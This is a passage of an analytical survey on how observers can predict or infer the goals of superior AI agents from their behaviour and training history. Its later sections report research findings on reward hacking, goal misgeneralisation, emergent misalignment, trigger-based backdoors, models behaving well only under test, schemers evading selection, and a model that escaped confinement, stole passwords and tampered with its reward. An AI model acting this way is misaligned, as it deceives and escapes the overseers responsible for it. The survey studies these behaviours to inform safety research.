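| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it had about 100 times the regret of a Bayesian with the right prior, because it kept choosing the worse option to avoid a trap that usually wasn't there.

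A less extreme Bayesian would probably have been careful too. By these figures, each choice of the trapped option loses 9.6 on average in a risky world, while avoiding the better option in a safe world gives up 0.4. Once it knows which option gives a reward more often, a Bayesian should avoid that option if it thinks the chance of a risky world is above 0.4 / (0.4 + 9.6), or 4%. The test shows how dangerous it is to be confidently wrong, but not that an observer needs a set of priors to avoid that danger.

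In another of their experiments, Aryal and colleagues told the agent only that one option paid off between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%, and that the rates could change at every step. The agent always chose the second, even if the first kept paying more. This is reasonable if an opponent could be setting the rates to lure the agent in, but it also means the agent ignores any amount of good behaviour, as Danaher feared.

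Such agents also need to learn quickly. A 2023 review, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, judged the general guarantees then available to be fairly weak. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, then proved a stronger result for a large class of repeated choices. The learner starts out not knowing which partial hypothesis is true, and an opponent controls everything that hypothesis leaves open. The learner's regret is how far it falls short of what someone who knew the true hypothesis could have guaranteed. Over *T* rounds, total regret grows only in proportion to √*T*, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

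That result put no limit on how much computation the learner would need. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case in which a reasonably fast program achieves nearly the same rate. They also showed that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so there is probably no fast program for them. An observer with limited computing power may therefore be able to learn only quite simple facts about a superior agent this way.

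## What behaviour alone can reveal

An observer with unlimited computing power and a complete record of an agent's actions might still not know what the agent wants or what it will do next, because agents with different goals and beliefs can behave in exactly the same way. Several theorems show what remains unknown in this case, which depends on what the observer can assume about the agent's goal, beliefs and skill at planning.

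### Any goal fits any behaviour

A chess player who loses every game may be a poor player trying to win or an excellent player trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this goes. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which gives a number for how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. The observer knows the agent's policy π, which is what it would do in every situation, and looks for a pair with

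*p*(*R*) = π.

Every reward function *R* can be paired with a planner that produces the agent's policy π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, since the observer already knows what the agent would do in all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about an AI trying to learn what people want, but their theorem applies equally to people watching an AI. It also limits how sure anyone can be of helping the agent, because whatever they do, some goal that fits its behaviour would make their regret at least half the maximum possible.

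### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that writes it out, and three rather silly pairs do very well:

- The agent values nothing, and its planner always produces π.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
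- The agent gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so its program can't be much shorter than the program for π. Each of these three needs only π and a few more lines of code, so all three are among the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any pair that fits produces another pair that fits. The reversal adds almost nothing to the program, so a pair with the exact opposite of the true goal is about as simple as the pair with the true goal.

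Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider correct is more complex than the silly ones. A correct account of a person would have to describe every bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. This part of the argument seems weaker for an artificial agent, which might have a simple goal and few biases, but reversing the goal would still add almost no complexity.

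Both results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program. In any ordinary language, though, taking a maximum or reversing a sign requires little code.

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they can't have got these assumptions from observation alone.

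An observer would naturally assume that a superior agent is good at getting what it wants. This rules out a planner that ignores the reward or seeks the lowest one, but it still allows a perfectly rational agent that wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues met the same difficulty when they allowed utility to depend on actions. The observer must also know where the agent is competent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that an agent that keeps failing at something may lack the ability rather than the goal.

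### What a known planner leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour even when the observer knows how the environment works and how the agent plans, and has unlimited data.

Some of them differ only by what researchers call potential shaping. Let Φ give a number to each state, and let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Two reward functions lead to the same behaviour if, for every move from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*,

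*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The added terms cancel along any path, except for one that depends only on where the agent starts. For example, suppose two delivery robots have γ = 0.9, and Φ is 10 while a robot holds a parcel and 0 otherwise.

| Event | First robot's reward | Second robot's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up a parcel | 0 | 9 |
| Carries it for one step | 0 | −1 |
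| Puts it down in the wrong place | 0 | −10 |
| Delivers it | 10 | 0 |

Suppose each robot picks up a parcel, carries it for one step and delivers it. The first gets 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the second gets 9 − 0.9 = 8.1. The totals also agree for every other plan. The second robot gets nothing for delivering parcels but delivers them just as reliably as the first, because it is rewarded for picking them up, penalised for carrying them and penalised heavily for leaving them in the wrong place.

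Potential shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment, so an observer who only wants to predict these robots doesn't need to tell them apart. The difference matters to an observer who wants to know their final goals. The first robot's final goal is to deliver the parcel, but the second delivers it only as a way to stop carrying it without dropping it somewhere else.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this limit to a 2002 result by the economists Magnac and Thesmar and adds that richer data would not remove it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the agent's choices depend only on differences in value between actions, so adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state does not change what the agent chooses. Researchers can pick one reward function by convention,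 but the others fit the behaviour just as well.

A more serious ambiguity arises when actions have uncertain results. Imagine a drinks machine with two buttons. One gives coffee or tea with equal probability, and the other always gives water. One customer values coffee and tea at 1 each. Another values coffee at 2 and tea at 0. Both value water at 0.8, so both press the first button every time, and an observer can't tell them apart however long they watch. But if the machine runs out of coffee and the first button gives only tea, the first customer will keep pressing it and the second will switch to water.

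Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that, for some set of actions, the chances of each result have changed. Then whatever values an observer chooses for those actions, some reward function fits all the old data and gives the actions those values on average. The theorem requires that rewards can depend on how an action turns out, as they do for the two customers. If rewards could depend only on the situation and the action, this ambiguity would disappear.

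The same work implies that a more competent agent may reveal less about its goal. A perfect optimiser always takes the best action, so the observer learns which action is best but not by how much. An agent that follows the exp(β*U*) rule makes mistakes, and their frequency shows how much better the best action is. If β is 1 and the agent picks one of two actions 73% of the time, the difference in value is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If it picks that action 95% of the time, the difference is about 3. But the observer has to know β and be sure that the agent's mistakes follow the rule, and Skalse and colleagues point out that people's mistakes rarely do.

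### Beliefs are uncertain too

Even someone who knows an agent's goal may wrongly predict its behaviour if they don't know what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. People can assume a dog wants food and use its behaviour to work out whether it has noticed an unattended meal. With a language model, they are often unsure of both the goal and the beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit its behaviour.

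A goal and a model of the world determine what an agent should do, so an observer who knows an agent's behaviour and its model can try to infer its goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) instead recovers the model from behaviour and a known goal. It proves that any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of simple tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and it gives algorithms for extracting that model.

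The model that matters most for prediction is a causal one, which describes what would happen if someone intervened. For example, patients given a drug to lower their blood pressure can fare differently from patients whose blood pressure was already low. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows that if an agent's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, an observer can represent the agent as having a causal model, probabilities and a utility function. It also shows when the causal model is unique. But the observer would need to know the agent's preferences among a great many interventions, and observers usually see only a few choices.

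An observer with less data has to assume more. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Ellis and Thysen that uses a single dataset of choices. The result assumes that the observer knows the utility function, that the agent's mistakes follow the exp(β*U*) pattern, and that no variable in the agent's causal model has two causes without a direct link between them. The observer can then infer from the choices which variables the agent thinks affect which others, but can't always distinguish between models that are equivalent for prediction.

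### Ruling out actions without knowing the model

An observer may not need to identify the agent's model if every model that fits the data leads the agent to avoid the same action. Bellot and colleagues, who introduced the AI system that chooses treatments, work out exactly when this happens.

The agent is treated as an optimiser with a causal model of the world. The model describes how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors, and an intervention replaces one of those dependencies with a fixed value. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility under its model, with utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can't see the model but can see the agent's inputs, its actions and the resulting utility. The data must include every action the agent could take, so they would be incomplete if the agent had always done the same thing.

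Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about what follows from each action are correct in the environment where the observer watched it. This is plausible for an agent that learned there by trial and error. Grounding does not directly constrain what the agent expects after an intervention.

An observer can rule out an action in a new situation if, under every model that fits the data, some other action is better. The agent is weakly predictable in that situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous actions.

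Their first theorem covers interventions that fix some variables at a value *z*. Let *c* be what the agent sees before it acts, *Y* the utility, and P_d and E_d the probabilities and averages in the data when the agent takes action *d*. The lowest expected utility that a grounded agent could assign to *d* after the intervention is

low(d) = E_d(Y | c, z) P_d(c, z) / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)),

and the highest it could assign to another action *e* is

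high(e) = (E_e(Y | c, z) P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)) / (P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)).

The observer can rule out *e* if low(d) is greater than high(e) for some *d*. If no such *d* exists, some model that fits all the data makes *e* at least as good as any alternative.

These formulas combine the data with a worst-case assumption. The data show how well each action works when the variables already have the value *z*. In all other cases, a share 1 − P(*z*) of the total, the observer has to allow that the intervention might make *d* useless and *e* perfect.

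### The treatment example in full

In the example, treatment A or B either works or doesn't, so utility is 1 or 0. Patients come in five equally common types, and only their blood pressure helps tell the types apart. Two of the types already have blood pressure at a certain level. The new patients also take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level, and the two models differ only in what happens to patients on this drug.

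| Type | Already at the level? | Works without the drug | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | No | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | No | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | B only | A only |

Without the drug, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%. Among patients already at the level, B always works and A works half the time, so an observer would expect the AI to give the new patients B. Under model 1 it would, because B works for 80% of them and A for 20%. But under model 2, A works for 80% and B for 40%, so the AI would choose A.

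The AI sees nothing about a patient before choosing, so the formulas are simple. B works for 40% of patients while their blood pressure is already at the level, so low(B) is 0.4. For A the figure is 20%, so low(A) is 0.2. Either treatment might also work for all of the 60% who weren't at the level, so high(A) is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and high(B) is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The preference gap, which is how much better the AI thinks B is than A, could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The AI's preference for A over B could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Since both numbers are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

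The data do tell the observer something, since without them both numbers would be −1. But in this set-up no results could have been enough. The observer can rule out A only if

P_B(z, works) + P_A(z, fails) > 1,

and neither term can exceed the share of patients who were already at the level. That share was 40%, and it has to be more than half. If it had been 80%, with B working for all of those patients and A for a quarter of them, the sum would have been 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The AI would then prefer B by at least 0.4, whatever it believed about everyone else. An observer can therefore make predictions about a new situation mainly when it was already common in the old one.

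### Loosening and tightening the limits

Bellot and colleagues recalculate the example under weaker assumptions. Each number below is the lowest possible preference gap. An observer could rule out a treatment only if the number in its column were positive.

| What the observer assumes | B over A (to rule out A) | A over B (to rule out B) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and the observer can measure its goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
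| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has a proxy goal with 0.9 correspondence | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI has a proxy goal with no known correspondence | −1 | −1 |

For the second row, they sampled probability distributions close to the true one, which can miss the worst case. A direct calculation gives slightly lower limits. If the AI underestimates each helpful probability by 0.1, the gaps fall to −0.6 and −0.9.

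In the proxy rows, the AI aims at its own idea of health rather than the medical measurement the observer uses. A correspondence of 0.9 means that when a patient is healthy by the measurement, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. For B over A, the limit is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. Even with a correspondence of 1, it would be −0.6 rather than −0.4, because the AI might still count as healthy some patients who are ill by the measurement. With a correspondence of 0, the observer can infer nothing from the data about what the AI would choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns, even though the AI is an ideal planner with accurate beliefs about its training environment.

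The limits also depend on the kind of change. Suppose the AI learns that something about blood pressure will be different but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any action, whatever the data, and both limits are −1. In the AI's model, the patients who now have a given reading might be exactly the ones for whom A works and B doesn't, or the reverse. Some information about the change helps. If the AI and the observer both know that 90% of an older population is at the level, up from 40%, the limits for those patients are −0.55 and −1.

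Watching the agent in several environments can help a lot. Suppose the new patients will have both blood pressure and diet fixed, and only 40% of the original patients matched on both. If the AI also worked in a trial that fixed blood pressure, and 80% of that trial's patients had the right diet, the unseen share falls from 60% to 20%. This only holds if the AI is grounded in the trial as well. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such environments never makes the limits worse.

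Knowing the causal structure can help even more. If blood pressure and recovery shared no hidden causes, the patients already at the level would be typical of everyone. B would work for all the new patients and A for half, so the observer could rule out A. Bellot and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which some measured variable accounts for the connection. But the assumption has to hold in the AI's model, and an observer who learns it from medical research can't be sure the AI has learned it too.

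All of these gains depend on the agent being competent. An agent that sometimes chooses an action that isn't the best is harder to predict, because the observer can rule out an action only if another is better by a clear margin. If the agent is superior, the observer can more easily assume that it has accurate beliefs and chooses well, but is less likely to have seen everything the agent takes into account. If a medical AI noticed something in patients' voices that nobody had recorded, the calculation would leave out part of *c*.

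### Harm, fairness and what the agent says

Behaviour reveals only some of what an agent believes about the consequences of its actions. In the example, A works for 40% of the original patients and B fails for 40%. These might be the same people or different people, so a grounded AI could believe that choosing B over A harms anywhere from none of its patients to 40% of them. Behaviour reveals even less about whether the AI believes its decisions are fair. On one definition, a decision is fair to someone if it would have turned out just as well for them had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent with the AI believing its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense, but that behaviour can't show it is even close to believing so.

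An agent asked what it believes might not answer truthfully. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. Suppose an AI inspects machines and gives many of them a 30% chance of being faulty. If it really believes 30%, its decision to shut down one of these machines should be unrelated to whether that machine turns out to be faulty. If it mostly shuts down the faulty ones, it is acting on information missing from its answer, and no utility function can reconcile its answer with its decisions. An agent can pass the test and still be lying, but failing it is strong evidence that the agent isn't acting on the belief it stated.

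### When the agent is also predicting the observer

An agent is harder to predict when it responds to what the observer does with the predictions than when the observer only watches. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, study two players who each show heads or tails every day. Ann wins a prize, such as ice cream, if the coins match, and Bob wins one if they don't. Neither knows exactly how much the other likes the prizes.

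Suppose Bob has alternated between heads and tails for ten days, and Ann expects tails next, so she plans to play tails. If Bob is equally good at predicting her, he will foresee this and play heads, which makes her prediction wrong. They can both predict correctly only if at least one of them intends to choose at random.

A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are exactly equally good. For Bob, this might require him to predict that Ann will play heads with probability exactly 0.4137…, a number that depends on his tastes. His prediction depends on the game so far, and the first ten days can go in only finitely many ways, so he has only finitely many possible predictions at that point. His tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that one of those predictions matches exactly is zero. This argument works for players who think only about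 today, and Foster and Young give a longer proof for players who plan ahead. In games of this kind, if the uncertainty about tastes is small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method they use. A player counts as having learned even if some predictions are bad, as long as the average error shrinks to zero.

An earlier theorem by Kalai and Lehrer seemed to imply the opposite, but its condition is hard to meet. They proved that players will learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. If Ann assumes that Bob has some fixed chance of playing heads each day, she gives no probability to his real strategy, which is to work out his best move each day and play it with certainty.

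This failure comes from the players' conflict, whereas two people trying to meet for lunch would be glad to be predictable. It can happen even when neither player is smarter than the other, so it isn't a case of Vinge's principle. Foster and Young add that an outside observer may still find regular patterns, such as a stable proportion of heads over many days.

A human overseer can be in either position. A researcher who studies an agent's past choices is like the spectator. An inspector who decides what to check by predicting where an agent will misbehave is more like Ann, if the agent can learn from earlier inspections and wants to avoid getting caught. Even an agent that only recognises tests and behaves well during them limits what an inspector can learn. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a finite set of test results may then fit several accounts of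 the agent's aims. The inspector can at least choose what to check at random, as in the game with the hidden coin.

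## What selection and training history predict

An observer who cannot work out an agent's motives from its behaviour may still know how it came to behave that way. Developers of an AI model know its training history, which covers what data it learned from, what they rewarded and which versions they discarded. An observer can use this history to learn which alternatives the training had a chance to remove, which they could not learn from a list of the agent's actions.

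### What selection can tell apart

Selection acts on what an agent does, so it cannot favour one of two motives that lead to the same behaviour in every situation that comes up during selection. For example, a frog that catches flies might be snapping at flies or at little black dots. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, explains the problem by distinguishing between selecting something and selecting *for* it. Nature has selected frogs that catch flies, but saying that it selected them *for* catching flies also implies that the same snapping would not have survived if most of the dots had been metal pellets.

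A breeder's purpose can settle such questions. Fodor imagines a grandmother who keeps the zinnias that fetch the best price at market. Those zinnias also have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price, because she would keep rootless ones if they sold better. Natural selection has no purpose, so Fodor sees nothing that could make "flies" the right description and "dots" the wrong one. Rafael Ventura reads this as a puzzle about what would have happened in other circumstances. His example is a dark type of fruit fly that also moves with an irregular rhythm. In dark surroundings, these flies would presumably do well because of their colour, but every dark fly that survives also has the irregular rhythm.

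In *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, Rosenberg (2012) answers that nature never selects for anything. It works like a filter, removing whatever does badly enough and letting everything else through. Suppose a harmful gene sits next to a very useful one on a chromosome. Animals inherit the two together, so the harmful gene survives. If the chromosome later breaks between them, some animals inherit only the harmful gene, and selection can start to remove it. Rosenberg accepts that a filter cannot give the frog a thought about flies in particular. He concludes that thoughts, including human ones, are less definite than the words people use for them.

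That is a broad conclusion to draw from one example, and an observer doesn't need it. An observer can find out whether the frog snaps at pellets by throwing some, without knowing what the frog has in mind. Rosenberg's example of the two genes is more useful here, because it shows that selection can distinguish between traits only after something has separated them. Developers, like the grandmother, have a purpose, but that purpose affects a model only if it changes which behaviour gets rewarded.

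### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* turns this reasoning into a method. Mallen and Shlegeris start by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. In their example, an AI writes programs, and its reward for each one is the number of tests the program passes plus a rating from a second network. A high reward gives whatever produced the behaviour more influence over what the AI does after deployment. That influence eventually has further effects, such as more paperclips if the AI wants them.

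The observer next takes a possible motive, finds its object on the diagram and asks whether an AI that competently pursued that object would increase its own influence. The observer can do this without working out the AI's actions. For example, an AI that wants paperclips in the long run needs its developers to deploy it, so it will try to score well in training.

Some motives are harder to judge because the observer has to know what the AI is able to do. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file where its developers record rewards. If the easiest way to get one is to pass the tests, the AI does as well in training as one that wants the reward itself. If it learns to edit the file without affecting the reward that training uses, it earns no reward for doing so.

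Three kinds of motive lead to the highest reward in this example. An AI might want reward, or the influence that comes with it, for its own sake. It might be a schemer, which wants that influence for some later purpose. Or it might have what Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, a mixture in just the right proportions of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the second network.

The motive the developers intended earns as much reward as the others only if the developers reward exactly what they want. If some coding tests are wrong, an AI that cares about correct code will fail them, while AIs with the other motives will give the wrong answers that pass. The intended motive may still survive, because training rarely pushes a model to the highest possible reward. Many current models probably never learn certain kinds of reward hacking (getting reward in ways the developers didn't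 intend) because they never try them during training.

The observer then needs a prior to choose among the motives that remain. Reward-seeking and scheming may be simpler than a kludge of several motives, since one aim covers every situation. The counting argument favours scheming over reward-seeking, because many different goals could lead a model to scheme. But a schemer must work out why reward helps its plans, and a network may learn to skip that step. A schemer that only ever pursues reward might also lose its original goal through disuse. Developers can also describe the motive they want so often that the model is likely to adopt it.

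Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to updating a prior on evidence. As an example with invented priors, suppose that reward-seeking, scheming and a kludge do equally well in training and the intended motive does slightly worse. Weak selection halves the weight of the intended motive relative to the others, and strong selection divides it by 1,000.

| Motive | Prior | After weak selection | After strong selection |
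|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 90% | 82% | 1% |
| Reward-seeking | 6% | 11% | 59% |
| Kludge | 3% | 5% | 30% |
| Scheming | 1% | 2% | 10% |

Selection greatly changes the chance that the agent has the intended motive, but reward-seeking remains six times as likely as scheming. That ratio comes entirely from the prior, so no amount of the same training would correct it if it were wrong.

Developers also select when they test a model and decide whether to deploy it. For example, they might credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, but a schemer that wants to be deployed should refuse. If such a test removed every reward-seeker and nothing else, the chance of scheming in the last column would rise from 10% to 24%. Selection can also work against schemers, because they may mistake a test for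 a real opportunity or give up some reward to pursue their goals in another way, such as copying themselves to another computer.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* compares an AI's possible motives to human ones like curiosity and the desire for status, which all survived in our ancestors but lead people into very different lives today. An experiment can look for signs of whether a model hacks because it wants reward or only out of a kludge of habits. A model that wants reward should find new and more drastic ways to get it as its abilities grow, while the hacks of a model with only habits are more likely to stay close to the ones that worked in training.

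### When the coin moves

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent could still get past the enemies and obstacles but pursued the wrong goal.

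From the success rate alone, an observer could easily have missed the problem and concluded that the agent was trying to collect coins. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent ran straight past coins it could have picked up, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

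An observer who knew the training history could have foreseen that the agent might learn to go right rather than to get the coin, because both earned exactly the same reward. The observer could also have ruled out goals like staying at the start, which makes the agent weakly predictable, but choosing between the coin and the right-hand end required a prior. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are simpler or that give more frequent feedback, and "go right" is a very simple goal.

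People had predicted failures like this one. In 2020, Evan Hubinger suggested training an agent to find cheese that is always in the upper right corner of a maze. Langosco and colleagues ran a version of this test, and the agent still went to the corner when they moved the cheese. In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a game in which an agent needs keys to open chests but gets a reward only for the chests. Langosco's team trained an agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

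Other details would have been much harder to predict. One agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training history fits a preference for colour and a preference for shape equally well, so an observer would need to know something about how such networks process images to predict this choice.

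Two parts of the same agent can learn different goals from the same history. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its moves and another, the critic, that estimated how well it was doing. The critic gave the highest values when the agent was against the end wall. To test whether the part that chose the moves was also aiming for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right.

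Developers can separate the two goals by varying the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agent became far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent pursue coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety. It kept favouring the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large region, which somewhat surprised the researchers. An observer can therefore tell from the training history that two goals coincided, but not how much variety it will take to separate them.

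### From insecure code to general malice

With a language model, it is harder even to list the likely goals. The best example is a study by Jan Betley and colleagues, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley's team fine-tuned several models, meaning they trained them further on a narrow set of examples, in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, when asked about things unrelated to code, the models sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or lied. The team called this emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model, but none of the models behaved this way all the time. Even a question about ruling the world drew such an answer only about half the time.

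*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two of the controls. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control is more revealing because the model still learned to write insecure code. An observer who knew only what code the model had learned to write would have expected it to turn out like the model trained on insecure code the user had not requested.

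The team also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. These models were misaligned in other ways too, but only when the trigger was present, so someone who tested them without knowing about it would have found nothing wrong. An observer who knew the training history would have known to test them with the trigger.

Selection explains some of this. The training examples were all about code, so they were equally consistent with a model that just writes bad code and one that is malicious in general. Owain Evans, who worked on *Emergent Misalignment*, proposed much the same explanation in a later talk: training pushed the models towards malice when writing code, and nothing pushed them back towards good behaviour elsewhere. This shows only that general malice was possible. Explaining why it was likely requires a prior, and the persona selection model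 of Marks and colleagues offers one. A programmer who secretly leaves security holes in a stranger's code is probably a bad person, while one who writes them for a security class probably isn't. The explanation is appealing, but Marks and colleagues published it a year after the result.

Before publishing, the team checked whether other researchers would have expected the result. They gave researchers who didn't know it a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the models' praise of Hitler. These ratings are better evidence than what people said afterwards, when many claimed to have expected the result. A follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, calls the survey result a sign of an alarming gap in what people understand about aligning models.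 Mowshowitz mentions one person who had correctly predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, but that prediction was so general that it would have fit very different results equally well.

Evans reported that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and also appeared in models that reason at length before answering. Its measured size depends on how the answers are graded, which is usually done by another language model. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026) argues for changing the grader's instructions. The post compares the old and new instructions using a small Qwen model's answers to 48 questions, each asked 15 times.

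### What models learn from cheating

Ordinary training can accidentally reward an AI model for cheating. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of the effects. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so.

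As The Decoder reported in its headline, the model became more likely to sabotage and lie when it had strict instructions not to hack. The training rewarded hacks anyway, so each one was also an act of disobedience. Inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that hacking is acceptable, reduced the wider misbehaviour. As with the insecure code for educational purposes, the behaviour is the same but implies something different about whoever does it.

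By then, an observer who knew about emergent misalignment could reasonably have predicted that cheating would spread to other kinds of misconduct. Three studies in 2026 tested how general this is. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In June, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models without any hints about hacks, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. In August, Qi, Wright and colleagues described a large Anthropic model they call Hacker-Opus, in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*.

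| Study | Training tasks | Misbehaviour beyond reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Real coding tasks used in developing Claude | Strong and consistent |
| Black and colleagues | Programming contest problems with three built-in hacks | Some, but it varied between models and runs |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Varied coding tasks with many possible hacks | Almost none |
| Qi and colleagues | 80 real training environments open to hacking | Severe when there was something to score, none found otherwise |

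All of these models learned to hack, so an observer who predicted only that would have been right every time. The wider effects were much less consistent, and Black and colleagues found that small changes to the training affected them. Some of their runs penalised a model for straying too far from its original behaviour. The penalised models still learned to hack but wrote out reasoning as if they were honestly solving the problem. The models without the penalty reasoned openly about the hacks and were more misaligned in other ways.

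Yudelson and Ivanov trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Both learned many hacks, such as reading the expected answers from the test files. They also hacked more often in new situations, including a chess test in which a model can cheat against Stockfish. But on tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious actors and similar behaviour, both models still scored close to zero, about the same as before training.

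The two researchers then tried to produce the wider misbehaviour on purpose. During training, they told the model that hacking was unsafe and completely unacceptable, but kept rewarding it for hacking. Its hacking dropped briefly and soon recovered, but it still didn't become misaligned in other ways. Its written reasoning never mentioned the warning. Someone who had read the Anthropic study and then looked at this training history would probably have predicted wider misalignment.

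Yudelson and Ivanov consider several explanations. When they fine-tuned the same models on bad examples, as Betley's team had done, both became broadly misaligned, so the choice of models is probably not the reason. Hints about hacks may matter more. In one version of the Anthropic experiment, the model first learned about hacks from made-up documents, which may have led it to treat reward hacking as a character trait linked to others. A model that discovers hacks for itself may just learn a set of tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov add that they may have trained their models too briefly, or on too few tasks other than programming.

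Hacker-Opus seems to have learned more than specific tricks. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of the computer it was confined to, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The model Qi and colleagues started from never made an unauthorised attack in these tests, so the training very probably caused the attacks. But Hacker-Opus behaved well when nothing in a test suggested it was being scored, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to get reward beyond the current task.

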